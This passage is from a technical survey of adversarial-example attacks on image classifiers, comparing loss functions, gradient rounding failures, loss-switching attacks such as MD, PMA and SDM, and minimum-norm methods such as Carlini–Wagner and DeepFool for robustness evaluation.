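| 3 | softplus(max p_i − p_t) | probabilities |
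| 4 | [0.5 − p_t]₊ | probabilities |
| 5 | −log(2p_t − 2), as printed | probabilities |
| 6 | [max z_i − z_t]₊ | logits |
| 7 | softplus(max z_i − z_t) | logits |

The fifth formula must contain a misprint, because 2p_t − 2 is never positive. The sixth applies the margin idea to a chosen class t. It reaches zero once t has the highest logit, and from then on only the size of the perturbation contributes to the objective.

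The choice of objective changed the size of the perturbations the attack needed by a factor of about three. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but it needed moderately larger perturbations than objectives 5, 6 and 7. Objectives 2, 3 and 4, which use probabilities, either needed larger perturbations than cross-entropy or often failed. Carlini and Wagner chose objective 6 for their own attack.

Their explanation is that a fixed constant c works only if the objective and the size of the perturbation stay roughly in balance during the search. For the first and fourth objectives, no single value kept the two in balance. A value large enough to move the search away from the original image also made its early steps greedy, so they reduced the objective by the easiest route and did too little to limit distortion.

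A fixed-budget attack such as PGD has no such constant, so the experiment is better evidence for using the margin loss in minimum-norm attacks of this type than in PGD.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

The weights in the cross-entropy gradient are probabilities that become tiny when the classifier is very confident. PGD under an l-infinity budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so tiny entries are a problem only when the computer rounds them to zero, which erases their sign.

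The failed image from the *SDM* pair shows how this stops an attack. Enlarging the weights of the network's last layer could multiply all the image's logits by 1,000. The classes would stay in the same order, so the prediction would not change, but the true-class logit would be 1,438 and the strongest rival's 1,036. Software normally subtracts the highest logit from all of them before computing the softmax, which would make the rival's contribution exp(−402), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁵.

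In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of any number below about −103.3 becomes exactly zero, according to Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. The other eight classes have exponents of −1,124 or lower, so their exponentials become zero as well. The true class therefore gets a probability of exactly 1, and every wrong class gets exactly 0. This makes p_y − 1 and the p_i of every wrong class zero, so all ten terms in the gradient formula disappear. The sign of the gradient is then also zero, so PGD does not change the image.

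A factor smaller than 1,000 is enough for this image. The rival class's logit is 0.402 below the largest, so a factor of about 257 takes its exponent below the 32-bit limit. In 16-bit arithmetic, where the limit is about −16.6, a factor of 42 is enough.

The same multiplication affects the other losses much less. The margin becomes −402 and its gradient grows a thousandfold, but the signs of the gradient, and therefore the PGD step, stay the same. DLR is −402 / 1,124, which is still −0.36.

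Croce and Hein showed how the scale of the logits affects a cross-entropy attack, using a CIFAR-10 defence that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images at an l-infinity budget of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little success. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Dividing the logits by a positive constant cannot change any prediction, so the original network had exactly as many adversarial examples as the rescaled ones, and the attack's poor result on it is an instance of gradient masking.

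### Margin against DLR

Rescaling the logits does not change the DLR loss, because the common factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either, since both are differences between logits. Croce and Hein designed it this way because neither operation changes the classifier's decision. They point out that the margin loss depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

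This weakness seldom matters in practice, because PGD discards the gradient's length under both l-infinity and l2 budgets. Rescaling harms the margin loss only if it makes numbers too large or too small to store.

Croce and Hein's results for individual models show how much the best loss depends on the defence. The four CIFAR-10 networks below are the adversarially trained network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the Atzmon defence, a network that Pang and colleagues trained in 2020 without adversarial training, and one of two that Wang and Zhang published in 2019. The first three results columns use the same attack, PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, with only the loss changed. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

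| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues | 85.72% | 0.53% | 0.58% | 0.00% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.06% | 65.76% | 48.62% | 26.93% |

Cross-entropy works slightly better than the other two losses on the adversarially trained network. On the Pang network, attacks using cross-entropy miss almost every adversarial example, while attacks using either of the other losses find nearly all of them. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have measured the Pang network's robust accuracy as 86%, when the true value is zero.

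On the Atzmon defence, the margin loss beats DLR by almost ten points at this step size, and by between four and five points with the best settings for each loss. This is surprising because the margin loss depends on scale, and Croce and Hein used the same defence to show why a loss should not depend on scale.

Croce and Hein compared the margin loss with DLR across all their models, using the best version of PGD or APGD for each loss. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The largest gap is on the Wang and Zhang network in the table, where the best margin attack left 56.71% of images correctly classified and the best DLR attack left 35.15%. DLR is therefore the safer choice if an evaluator can run only one, although the two losses have similar average results.

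These results do not explain why DLR does so well on that network. Croce and Hein note that its denominator favours inputs where the top two logits are close together and the third is well below them, which biases the search towards changing the decision. But the network is also one of those where PGD works best with the extreme step size of 2ε, a sign that its gradients are misleading. The network's measured robust accuracy was still about eight points higher under the best DLR attack than under AutoAttack.

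Under l2 budgets, the three losses gave nearly the same results. Against randomised defences, which add chance to the classifier's computations, cross-entropy did better than DLR in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests. In one, it reduced robust accuracy to 7.19%, compared with 12.63% for DLR. An image barely across the decision boundary may be classified correctly again on the next random draw. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the prediction has changed, which makes the error more likely to persist across draws.

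### Rounding errors short of zero

Rounding can also make a gradient wrong without making it zero. If the factor of 1,000 in the earlier example is reduced to 100, the rival's logit trails by 40.2 and its probability p_i is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic can store. But the true class's probability p_y differs from 1 by the same tiny amount, so it is rounded to 1 and the computed p_y − 1 is zero. The gradient keeps the term that raises the rival's logit but loses the equally large term that lowers the true class's logit.

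Yu and colleagues study how such errors compare in size with the gradient itself. They multiply the logits by a factor c before computing cross-entropy, and rearrange the gradient into a sum whose leading term is:

c (1 − p_(1)) ∇(z_(2) − z_(1))

Here p_(1) is the highest probability after rescaling. Until the attack succeeds, the true class ranks first and z_(2) − z_(1) is the margin, so this is the term that most needs to be accurate. Yu and colleagues assume that the rounding error has a fixed upper limit, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers. The relative error is then smallest when c(1 − p_(1)) is largest. This product is small when c is very small, and also when c is very large, because p_(1) is then close to 1. The best value of c therefore lies in between.

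It is convenient to write c = t / (z_(1) − z_(2)), so that t is the gap between the top two logits after rescaling. In 2023, Yu and Xu had proposed a loss called MIFPE that sets t to 1. The 2025 version, T-MIFPE, calculates a new value before every iteration:

t* = (z_(1) − z_(2)) B (B − 1) / (−S)

B = Σ exp(c(z_j − z_(1))) and S = Σ (z_j − z_(1)) exp(c(z_j − z_(1))), summed over all classes j

The attack treats c as a constant when differentiating the loss. Once an untargeted attack has succeeded, a different term matters and a larger t is always better. Yu and colleagues therefore choose t from the point at which the true class's exponential would become zero.

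B and S both depend on c, and therefore on t, so the formula only defines t* implicitly, although the paper's derivation treats the condition as linear in t. Solving it numerically gives a t* of about 1.28 for a two-class problem and about 0.88 for the failed image in the *SDM* pair. In both cases, setting t to 1 brings c(1 − p_(1)) within 4% of its maximum, so according to the theory, the older rule can be improved only slightly.

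Experiments by Yu and colleagues, who ran PGD for 100 iterations with each loss, support this. On 15 CIFAR-10 models tested under an l-infinity budget, T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 percentage points compared with MIFPE. On two ImageNet models it did very slightly worse. Both versions beat ordinary cross-entropy on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. On the Atzmon defence, cross-entropy left 79.12% of images correctly classified, T-MIFPE left 40.12%, and the margin loss, without any correction, left 40.07%.

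The improvement on that defence fits the rounding explanation, since the defence's unscaled gradients are known to vanish. The explanation is less convincing for the many other models that are ordinary adversarially trained networks. On one of them, robust accuracy was 56.85% under cross-entropy, 55.22% under the margin loss and 53.66% under T-MIFPE. The *SDM* image, which comes from a classifier with moderate logits, suggests another cause. At its original scale, c(1 − p_(1)) is 0.70, and the best rescaling raises it only to 0.92, which slightly reduces an error that was already around one part in several million.

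The rescaling also changes how much weight the gradient gives each class. With t = 1, the logits of that image grow by a factor of about 2.5, and the strongest rival's share of the weight rises from 29% to 63%. The attack then behaves more like one that uses the margin loss, though the other classes still have some weight. On networks with moderate logits, this change of direction seems a more likely source of the gains than reduced rounding error. Running ordinary cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help to separate the two explanations, since it would reduce the rounding error without changing the weights.

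Rounding also doesn't explain everything a gradient attack misses. On an MNIST network whose lowest known robust accuracy is 90.85%, the measured robust accuracy was 93.07% with T-MIFPE and 93.06% with cross-entropy.

### Classifiers with two classes

Two-class problems separate the ranking problem from the rounding problem. With only one wrong class, cross-entropy becomes a function of the margin:

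CE = log(1 + exp(M))

With two classes, cross-entropy (CE) rises whenever the margin (M) rises, so the two losses rank images in the same order. Their gradients also point in the same direction, because ∇CE is ∇M multiplied by the wrong class's probability. In exact arithmetic, APGD under an l-infinity budget would take identical steps with either loss, since it uses only the signs of the gradient and whether the loss has gone up. Any difference between the results must come from rounding.

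*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on classifiers for voting machines, which label a 40 by 50 pixel scan of a ballot bubble as marked or unmarked. The networks had no defence against adversarial examples, but they became extremely confident because the task is easy. On ResNet-20, a small residual network, trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 test bubbles, whereas on a linear classifier it was never zero.

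Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem by hand for two similar-looking marks. The first had logits of 49.218 and −48.582, which gave the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic holds at full precision, and it became zero in their calculation. The second had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, which gave the wrong class a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, large enough to leave a usable gradient.

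DLR could not be used as a remedy, because a two-class model has no third-highest logit. Using the second-highest instead would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image and 1 for every misclassified one, with no gradient anywhere. Any loss that is unaffected by both shifting and rescaling the two logits has the same problem, because it can depend only on which logit is larger, and a surrogate loss is meant to replace that yes-or-no test.

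Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator of DLR, which is the margin loss. They ran APGD with both losses on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles per model. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-20 and CaiT, a transformer. Some training sets also contained ambiguous marks close to the boundary between blank and filled.

| Network and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
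|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 50.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| CaiT, with ambiguous marks | Margin | 100% | 50.0% | 9.2% | 0% |

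An l-infinity budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole image, including turning a blank bubble into a filled one. A classifier that can tell the two apart therefore cannot have 100% robust accuracy at that budget. True robust accuracy also cannot rise with the budget, but the measured value rises from 16.8% to 64.7%. Neither anomaly appears with the margin loss. On CaiT, the two losses agree to within 0.2 points, as expected when rounding does not interfere.

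## Attacks that change their loss or target during the search

An attack that uses only one loss can get stuck where that loss stops rising, even though a misclassified image exists within the perturbation budget. Switching to a different loss or target class would give the search a new direction from the same point. Since 2019, several attacks have switched one or the other, either partway through a run or between runs.

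### Imbalanced gradients

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of ∇z_r, which raises the rival class's logit, and −∇z_y, which lowers the true class's logit. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Imbalanced Gradients* that these two terms can pull a pixel value in opposite directions, and when they do, the larger term determines the direction of the step.

Suppose that an attack can change each of two pixel values by up to 2 units and that the margin starts at −1. At the original image, the terms are:

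∇z_r = (−1, 0.1)

−∇z_y = (3, 0.1)

∇M = (2, 0.2)

Both entries of the sum are positive, so PGD raises both values. Raising the first value lowers the rival's logit by 1 per unit and the true class's by 3, so the margin grows by 2 per unit while those rates hold. But suppose the true-class logit responds to the first value only within 0.2 units of its starting point. Beyond that, only the rival's term remains, and it pushes the first value back down. With short steps, the attack settles near a change of (0.2, 2), where the margin is −0.2 and the classifier is still right. An attack that followed ∇z_r alone would have found a change of (−2, 2), which gives a margin of 0.8.

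The full gradient was correct at the starting point, but it gave the attack a poor search direction because the dominant term stopped having an effect after a short distance.

To test whether this happens in real networks, Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on five CIFAR-10 defences, using the margin loss and then each of its terms separately. On a network with standard adversarial training, each term alone did worse than the full margin loss. The other four networks used variants of adversarial training: adversarial interpolation, feature scattering, bilateral training and sensible training. On these, raising the rival's logit alone caused more misclassifications than using the full margin loss.

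The first three of those methods use label smoothing, which trains a network to spread some of its probability evenly over the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues suspected that this makes the wrong classes' logits respond weakly to the image. To test this, they added label smoothing to standard adversarial training. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but under their own attack it hardly changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%. Evaluating with PGD alone would therefore have overstated the benefit of label smoothing by almost six points.

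Random sampling does not reveal the problem. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, tried 100,000 random points within the budget for each, and found no adversarial examples.

### Margin decomposition

Their attack, margin decomposition (MD), uses the two terms separately before combining them. A run of 100 steps works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget.
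2. For 20 steps, follow one term. Successive runs alternate between raising the rival's logit and lowering the true class's.
3. For the other 80 steps, follow the full margin.
4. Keep the point with the highest margin found so far in any run.

In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and falls smoothly to zero along a cosine curve.

Ma and colleagues tested MD on 17 CIFAR-10 defences at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. On all 17, it gave a lower robust accuracy than PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, output-diversified starts and APGD with the DLR loss. Its lead over the best of these four ranged from 0.5 to 6.4 percentage points and exceeded 2 points on six defences.

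MD keeps this lead even when PGD gets many restarts. On the four defences with the clearest imbalance, Ma and colleagues gave PGD 100 runs of 400 steps, or 40,000 gradient computations per image. PGD still left 56% to 71% of images correctly classified, compared with 39% to 45% for MD. The PGD figures come from a sample of 1,000 images, but the gap on each defence is at least 16 points, which is too large to be sampling error. Ma and colleagues think the imbalance extends over wide regions around an image, so a new random start usually has the same misleading gradient.

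A more serious objection is that MD's advantage over PGD may come partly from its larger steps. PGD took steps of 0.8/255 in the main comparison and 2/255 in the restart test, while MD begins with steps of 16/255. Ma and colleagues found that MD worked better with long first steps. On the adversarial-interpolation network, PGD left 73.05% of images correctly classified and MD left 45.07%. APGD with the DLR loss, which also begins with steps of 16/255 but does not decompose the loss, left 52.87%. About 20 of the 28 percentage points between PGD and MD could therefore be gained without decomposition.

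### One run for each wrong class

The margin loss also steers the search towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even though another class may be easier to reach. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give an example with a linear classifier that has two inputs and three classes. At a point in class 1, the logit for class 2 is 0.547 below the logit for class 1, and the logit for class 3 is 0.593 below it, so the margin loss steers the search towards class 2.

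However, the boundary with class 3 is nearer. A move straight towards class 3 closes the gap by 1.19 per unit of l2 distance, compared with 0.76 for class 2, so the class 3 boundary is 0.50 away and the class 2 boundary is 0.72 away. With a budget of 0.55, the margin attack fails with a final margin of −0.13, while an attack aimed at class 3 succeeds with a margin of about 0.06. (Antoniou and colleagues state a budget of 0.4, but their printed numbers allow no adversarial example within it.) All the logits are linear here, so the failure comes entirely from the choice of target.

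Gowal, Uesato and colleagues proposed a direct remedy in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019). Their attack, MultiTargeted, makes a separate run for each wrong class t, with the loss:

z_t − z_y

As with restarts, an image counts as robust only if every run fails. For a linear classifier, each run's loss is linear, so the run can find its exact maximum, and together the runs find the worst case. Croce and Hein's targeted DLR loss applies the same idea to APGD. Its denominator uses the fourth-highest logit, so the loss works only for classifiers with at least four classes.

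Targeting every wrong class for 100 steps each takes 900 steps per image on CIFAR-10, 9,900 on CIFAR-100 and 99,900 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Evaluators therefore target only some classes. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses nine targets per image. This can miss an adversarial example if the only class within reach is not among the nine.

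Ma and colleagues used their 17 CIFAR-10 models to compare three attacks that try every class as a target: MultiTargeted with the margin loss, APGD with targeted DLR, and a targeted version of MD. The table gives the robust accuracy of five of the models under these attacks and the untargeted ones.

| Training method | PGD | MD | Margin, every class | DLR, every class | MD, every class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
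| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 66.30% | 37.53% | 37.54% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 43.37% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
| Sensible training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 48.40% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| Bilateral training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 57.51% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.67% | 44.52% | 44.49% |

Decomposition adds little when the attack makes a separate run for each target class. Targeted MD and targeted DLR differ by less than 0.1 points on 13 of the 17 models, and targeted MD's largest lead is 1.5 points, on the bilateral training model.

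Trying every class is not always enough. On the adversarial-interpolation network, the plain targeted margin attack still left 66.30% of images correctly classified. It used steps of 0.8/255, while both stronger attacks started with steps of 2ε. The short steps probably explain much of that failure, because targeted DLR lowered accuracy to 37.53% without splitting the margin into its terms.

### Switching between complete losses

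Antoniou and colleagues divide a PGD run into equal stages, each with a different loss, and start each stage where the previous one ended. They tested the attack on 25 public models (15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet), using 100 steps of size ε/4 and no restarts.

Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy more than either loss alone on all 25 models. Robust accuracy was lower than with the better single loss by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Adding DLR as a third stage changed little, and switching between margin and DLR gave almost the same result as margin alone, presumably because the two losses are similar.

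These gains could come simply from trying two losses, or from switching to a second loss partway through one search. Antoniou and colleagues ran further tests to separate the two effects. The figures below are averages over the 15 CIFAR-10 models, and every version uses 100 steps in total.

| How the attack uses the losses | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 58.47% |
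| Margin throughout | 56.95% |
| Weighted sum of both, better of two weightings | 56.87% |
| Margin for 50 steps, then cross-entropy for 50 | 56.20% |
| Separate 50-step runs, success in either counts | 56.08% |
| Cross-entropy for 50 steps, then margin for 50 | 55.80% |

Running the attack separately with each loss lowered accuracy by 0.87 points compared with using the margin loss alone. Starting the margin-loss run from the point that cross-entropy reached lowered it by only another 0.28 points. Reversing the order did worse than keeping the runs separate. A weighted sum of the two losses hardly improved on the margin loss, so an attack has to use the losses one at a time to get most of the benefit.

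Antoniou and colleagues compared their three-loss attack with MD and with GAMA-PGD, which Sriramanan and colleagues published in 2020. GAMA-PGD adds a guiding term to the margin loss. This term rewards a large squared difference between the classifier's outputs for the altered and original images, and its weight decays to zero during the run. The search therefore first moves away from the original output in whatever direction is easiest, then concentrates on the margin.

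For each comparison, Antoniou and colleagues ran their attack with the other attack's step-size schedule. With 100 steps and no restarts, their attack was stronger than MD on 13 of 15 models, by an average of 0.15 points across those 13, and slightly weaker on the other two. It was stronger than GAMA-PGD on 11 models and tied on two. The differences from GAMA-PGD were at most 0.2 points, except on one model where the gap was 1.10. The pattern was similar with five restarts. All three attacks therefore share much of their advantage over ordinary PGD, and how each one changes the loss matters less.

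Jitter, published in 2021, rescales the classifier's outputs and adds random noise to them before computing the loss. MOS-Attack uses several losses at the same time instead of one after another. It works on several perturbations, each of which requires its own passes through the network, so an iteration takes several times as much computation as a PGD step.

### A margin between probabilities

Xie and colleagues obtain a gradual change from one loss to another with a single formula. Their probability margin replaces the logits in the margin loss with probabilities:

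PM = p_r − p_y

Its gradient is a weighted sum of two familiar ones:

∇PM = p_y ∇CE + p_r ∇(log p_r)

The first part lowers the true class's probability, as ordinary cross-entropy attacks do, and the second raises the rival class's probability. When the classifier is confident, p_y is much larger than p_r and the attack behaves like a cross-entropy attack. As the image approaches the decision boundary, the weights become equal and the sum points in the direction of the logit margin. The loss therefore shifts automatically from cross-entropy to margin, the order that worked best for Antoniou and colleagues.

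It also inherits cross-entropy's rounding problem, so on a defence with very large logits the probability margin would fail where the logit margin works.

Xie and colleagues tested the probability margin loss on 29 leading models from the RobustBench leaderboard, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They changed only the loss in each comparison, so differences in step rules or restarts cannot explain the results. With both PGD and APGD, the probability margin beat cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on every model. The gain over the best of those three losses was often below 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 but averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet.

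Their full method, the probability margin attack (PMA), uses this loss in MD's two-stage procedure, with 25 of the 100 steps in the first stage. It improved on MD by at most 0.55 points. Ma and colleagues intended MD to alternate between its two terms from one run to the next. Each attack had only one run in this comparison, so neither could alternate, which may have weakened MD.

Xie and colleagues found that dividing PMA's 100 steps among five runs weakened the attack on all six models they tried. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy rose from 67.72% to 68.18%. Pairing PMA with a targeted attack was more useful. Of the 16 attacks they paired with it on ten CIFAR-10 models, targeted versions of APGD gave the best results and lowered robust accuracy by up to a further 0.52 points. PMA alone came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models, in about 3% of AutoAttack's running time.

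PMA needs little computation, so Xie and colleagues could attack five leading ImageNet models on a million images selected from a collection of captioned photographs. These images have no ImageNet labels, so the test treats the model's prediction on the unaltered image as correct and measures how often the attack fails to change it. The attack failed on more than 59% of the ImageNet test images and less than 19% of the new ones.

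The large drop is more likely to come from the kind of images used than from their number. Many of the images may not show any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes clearly, so a prediction on one of them can be close to a tie and easy to change. Xie and colleagues describe the drop as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation, but using more images from the same source would only make the estimate more precise.

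On the million images, PMA's result was 3.56 to 11.86 points lower than that of PGD with cross-entropy and the same number of steps. On the ImageNet test set, the corresponding difference in robust accuracy for these five models was about 2 to 9 points.

### Cycles, stages and steps

*SDM*, the 2026 paper whose image pair illustrated the weakness of cross-entropy, introduces an attack called Sequential Difference Maximization. The attack repeats the same cycle several times. Each cycle has five stages with different losses, and each stage takes a fixed number of PGD steps, starting from the last point of the stage before. A run of 500 steps uses four cycles with 25 steps per stage.

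In the first stage, the loss is −p_y. In stage n, from the second to the fifth, and for as long as the classifier is right, the formula simplifies to:

(p_r − p_y) / (p_r − p_(n) + 10⁻¹⁰)

Here p_(n) is the nth-highest probability. In the third stage, the attack can raise the loss by closing the gap between the true class and its rival or by lowering the probability of the third-ranked class. The later stages do the same with the fourth- and fifth-ranked classes. Lowering these probabilities is meant to free probability for the rival.

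In SDM's first stage, the gradient of −p_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y, so under an l-infinity budget both losses give the same steps. In the second stage, p_(2) is the rival's own probability, which leaves only the small constant in the denominator. The loss is then the probability margin multiplied by 10¹⁰, and this scaling does not change the steps either. Until it succeeds, SDM therefore begins each cycle with cross-entropy, then switches to the probability margin, and differs from earlier attacks only after that.

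Liu and colleagues tested SDM on two architectures, three datasets and four kinds of adversarial training, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and SDM each ran for 500 steps, and APGD had ten runs of 50 steps. The table shows the percentage of test images misclassified after each attack, averaged over the four training methods.

| Architecture and dataset | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | APGD | SDM |
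|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 49.26% | 52.47% | 50.07% | 54.30% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 72.32% | 75.82% | 73.02% | 77.36% |
| ResNet-34, Mini-ImageNet | 74.74% | 77.66% | 75.69% | 80.22% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 51.26% | 55.18% | 52.00% | 56.56% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 73.20% | 76.09% | 73.81% | 77.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Mini-ImageNet | 74.09% | 77.12% | 74.73% | 79.13% |

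SDM leads PGD by 4.5 to 5.5 points and APGD by 3.9 to 4.6, but it leads the Carlini–Wagner attack by only 1.4 to 2.6. Liu and colleagues do not name the loss they used for APGD, but the results suggest cross-entropy. APGD did only slightly better than PGD, and on one CIFAR-10 network it broke almost every image that PGD broke. With the margin or DLR loss, it should have come much closer to the Carlini–Wagner attack. If APGD did use cross-entropy, much of SDM's lead over it comes from replacing that loss, which earlier attacks had already done. The comparison also leaves out the methods that SDM most resembles, which are MD, alternating losses and the probability margin.

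Splitting APGD's budget into ten short runs may also have weakened it, since APGD reaches higher losses in longer runs. Tuning is a smaller concern. Liu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps using some of the same kinds of network that they later used for testing. This choice changed the success rate by about 3 points on average with 10 steps in total. With 50 steps, the four settings they tried differed by only a few hundredths of a point, so tuning can hardly explain a four-point lead at 500 steps.

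The loss that Liu and colleagues chose for APGD when running it alone does not affect the comparison with AutoAttack. On eight ResNet-34 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SDM's average success rate was 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the computation. SDM did slightly better on the two networks with standard adversarial training and worse on the other six. This is a strong result for a single attack, though PMA had achieved similar results on public models.

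SDM's lead over APGD was smaller on six ImageNet models with different architectures, five of them robust models from RobustBench, averaging 1.24 points with 100 steps. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, SDM was ahead by 1.4 to 1.5 points at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, but APGD was slightly ahead from 16/255 upwards, where both attacks broke more than 92% of the images.

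## Searching for the smallest perturbation

Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, whereas the attacks described so far search within a budget the evaluator has chosen.

### One distance per image

A minimum-norm attack returns one distance for each image, and the image counts as robust at every budget below that distance. If five images have distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, where 0 marks an image the classifier already gets wrong, robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 0.3 and 20% at 0.5. One run therefore gives the whole plot of robust accuracy against ε, which Scionis and colleagues call the robustness-perturbation curve. A run of PGD or APGD gives one point on this curve. Since the returned distances are never smaller than the true minimum distances, the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

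The search is difficult because its two aims conflict. Raising the misclassification margin usually means moving further from the original image, and reducing the perturbation usually restores the correct prediction. At the best solution, the image lies on the decision boundary, and the pull towards a larger margin cancels the pull towards the original image. Minimum-norm attacks differ mainly in how they balance the two aims during the search.

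### A price for distortion

Carlini and Wagner's attack, whose loss functions appeared earlier, puts both aims into one objective. For a chosen wrong class t, the l2 version minimises:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · [max z_i − z_t + κ]₊

The maximum runs over all classes except t. The constant κ sets by how much the logit of t must exceed every other logit, and an evaluator who wants the smallest perturbation sets it to 0.

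The constant c sets the balance between the two aims. Suppose that class t trails by 1 and gains 2 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 0.5 away. Up to the boundary, the objective at distance d is d² + c(1 − 2d). If c is 0.3, the minimum is at d = 0.3 and the attack stops short of the boundary. Once c reaches 0.5, the minimum is on the boundary. A much larger c would work equally well in this linear example, but in a real network it causes the greedy early steps described earlier.

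The attack therefore repeats the whole minimisation for different values of c, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes an implementation that uses binary search and stops searching for an image if c exceeds an upper limit. Trying ten values of c with 1,000 iterations each takes 10,000 gradient computations per image. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that fixing c makes the attack faster, but the attack then no longer adapts c to each image.

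A change of variables keeps the pixels in range. As *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) gives it, the attack optimises w, from which it computes the image:

x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

This value lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so the attack needs no projection and can use Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step size to each variable.

The l-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for all the others. Carlini and Wagner's l-infinity attack therefore replaces the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), the attack then lowers τ until it can no longer find a solution.

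Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a less computationally demanding but often less accurate substitute for targeting every wrong class and keeping the closest result. On ImageNet, they targeted 100 randomly chosen classes instead of every wrong class. In one extreme case, they made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

### Updating the price during the run

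Two later attacks avoid the outer search over c by adjusting the weight on misclassification during optimisation. Both start from the Lagrangian, which turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by adding the constraint, multiplied by λ, to the objective.

ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty that grows with the square of the violation. Let h be the amount by which the true class still leads, so that h is negative once the attack has succeeded. In the textbook version of the method, the multiplier changes as follows:

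λ ← max(0, λ + ρh)

With ρ = 10 and λ = 1, a lead of h = 0.3 raises λ to 4, which pushes the next steps harder towards the boundary. If the image then overshoots to h = −0.1, λ falls to 3, and reducing the perturbation counts for more. The textbook method completes a full minimisation between updates of λ, but ALMA saves computation by updating λ throughout a single run.

PDPGD, short for primal-dual proximal gradient descent, treats the problem as a game between the perturbation, which lowers the Lagrangian, and the multiplier, which raises it. To handle norms that have kinks or jumps, it takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, then a proximal step that applies an exact formula for the norm. For l1, the formula moves every change towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.02, changes of 0.05, −0.03 and 0.01 become 0.03, −0.01 and 0. A plain gradient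 step would rarely make a change exactly zero.

### Stepping to a linearised boundary

For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary follows directly from the logits and their gradients. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, applies this formula repeatedly. At the current image, it replaces each logit by its linear approximation and estimates the l2 distance to the boundary with every wrong class i:

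(z_y − z_i) / ‖∇(z_i − z_y)‖₂

DeepFool moves the image to the nearest of these boundaries, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the prediction changes. In the three-class example from the previous section, where the boundaries were 0.72 and 0.50 away, it would choose the class with the nearer boundary, even though that class had the lower logit.

DeepFool usually needs few steps, but it can't improve the perturbation it finds. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point, not from the original image, so a path that bends can end at a misclassified image further from the original than necessary.

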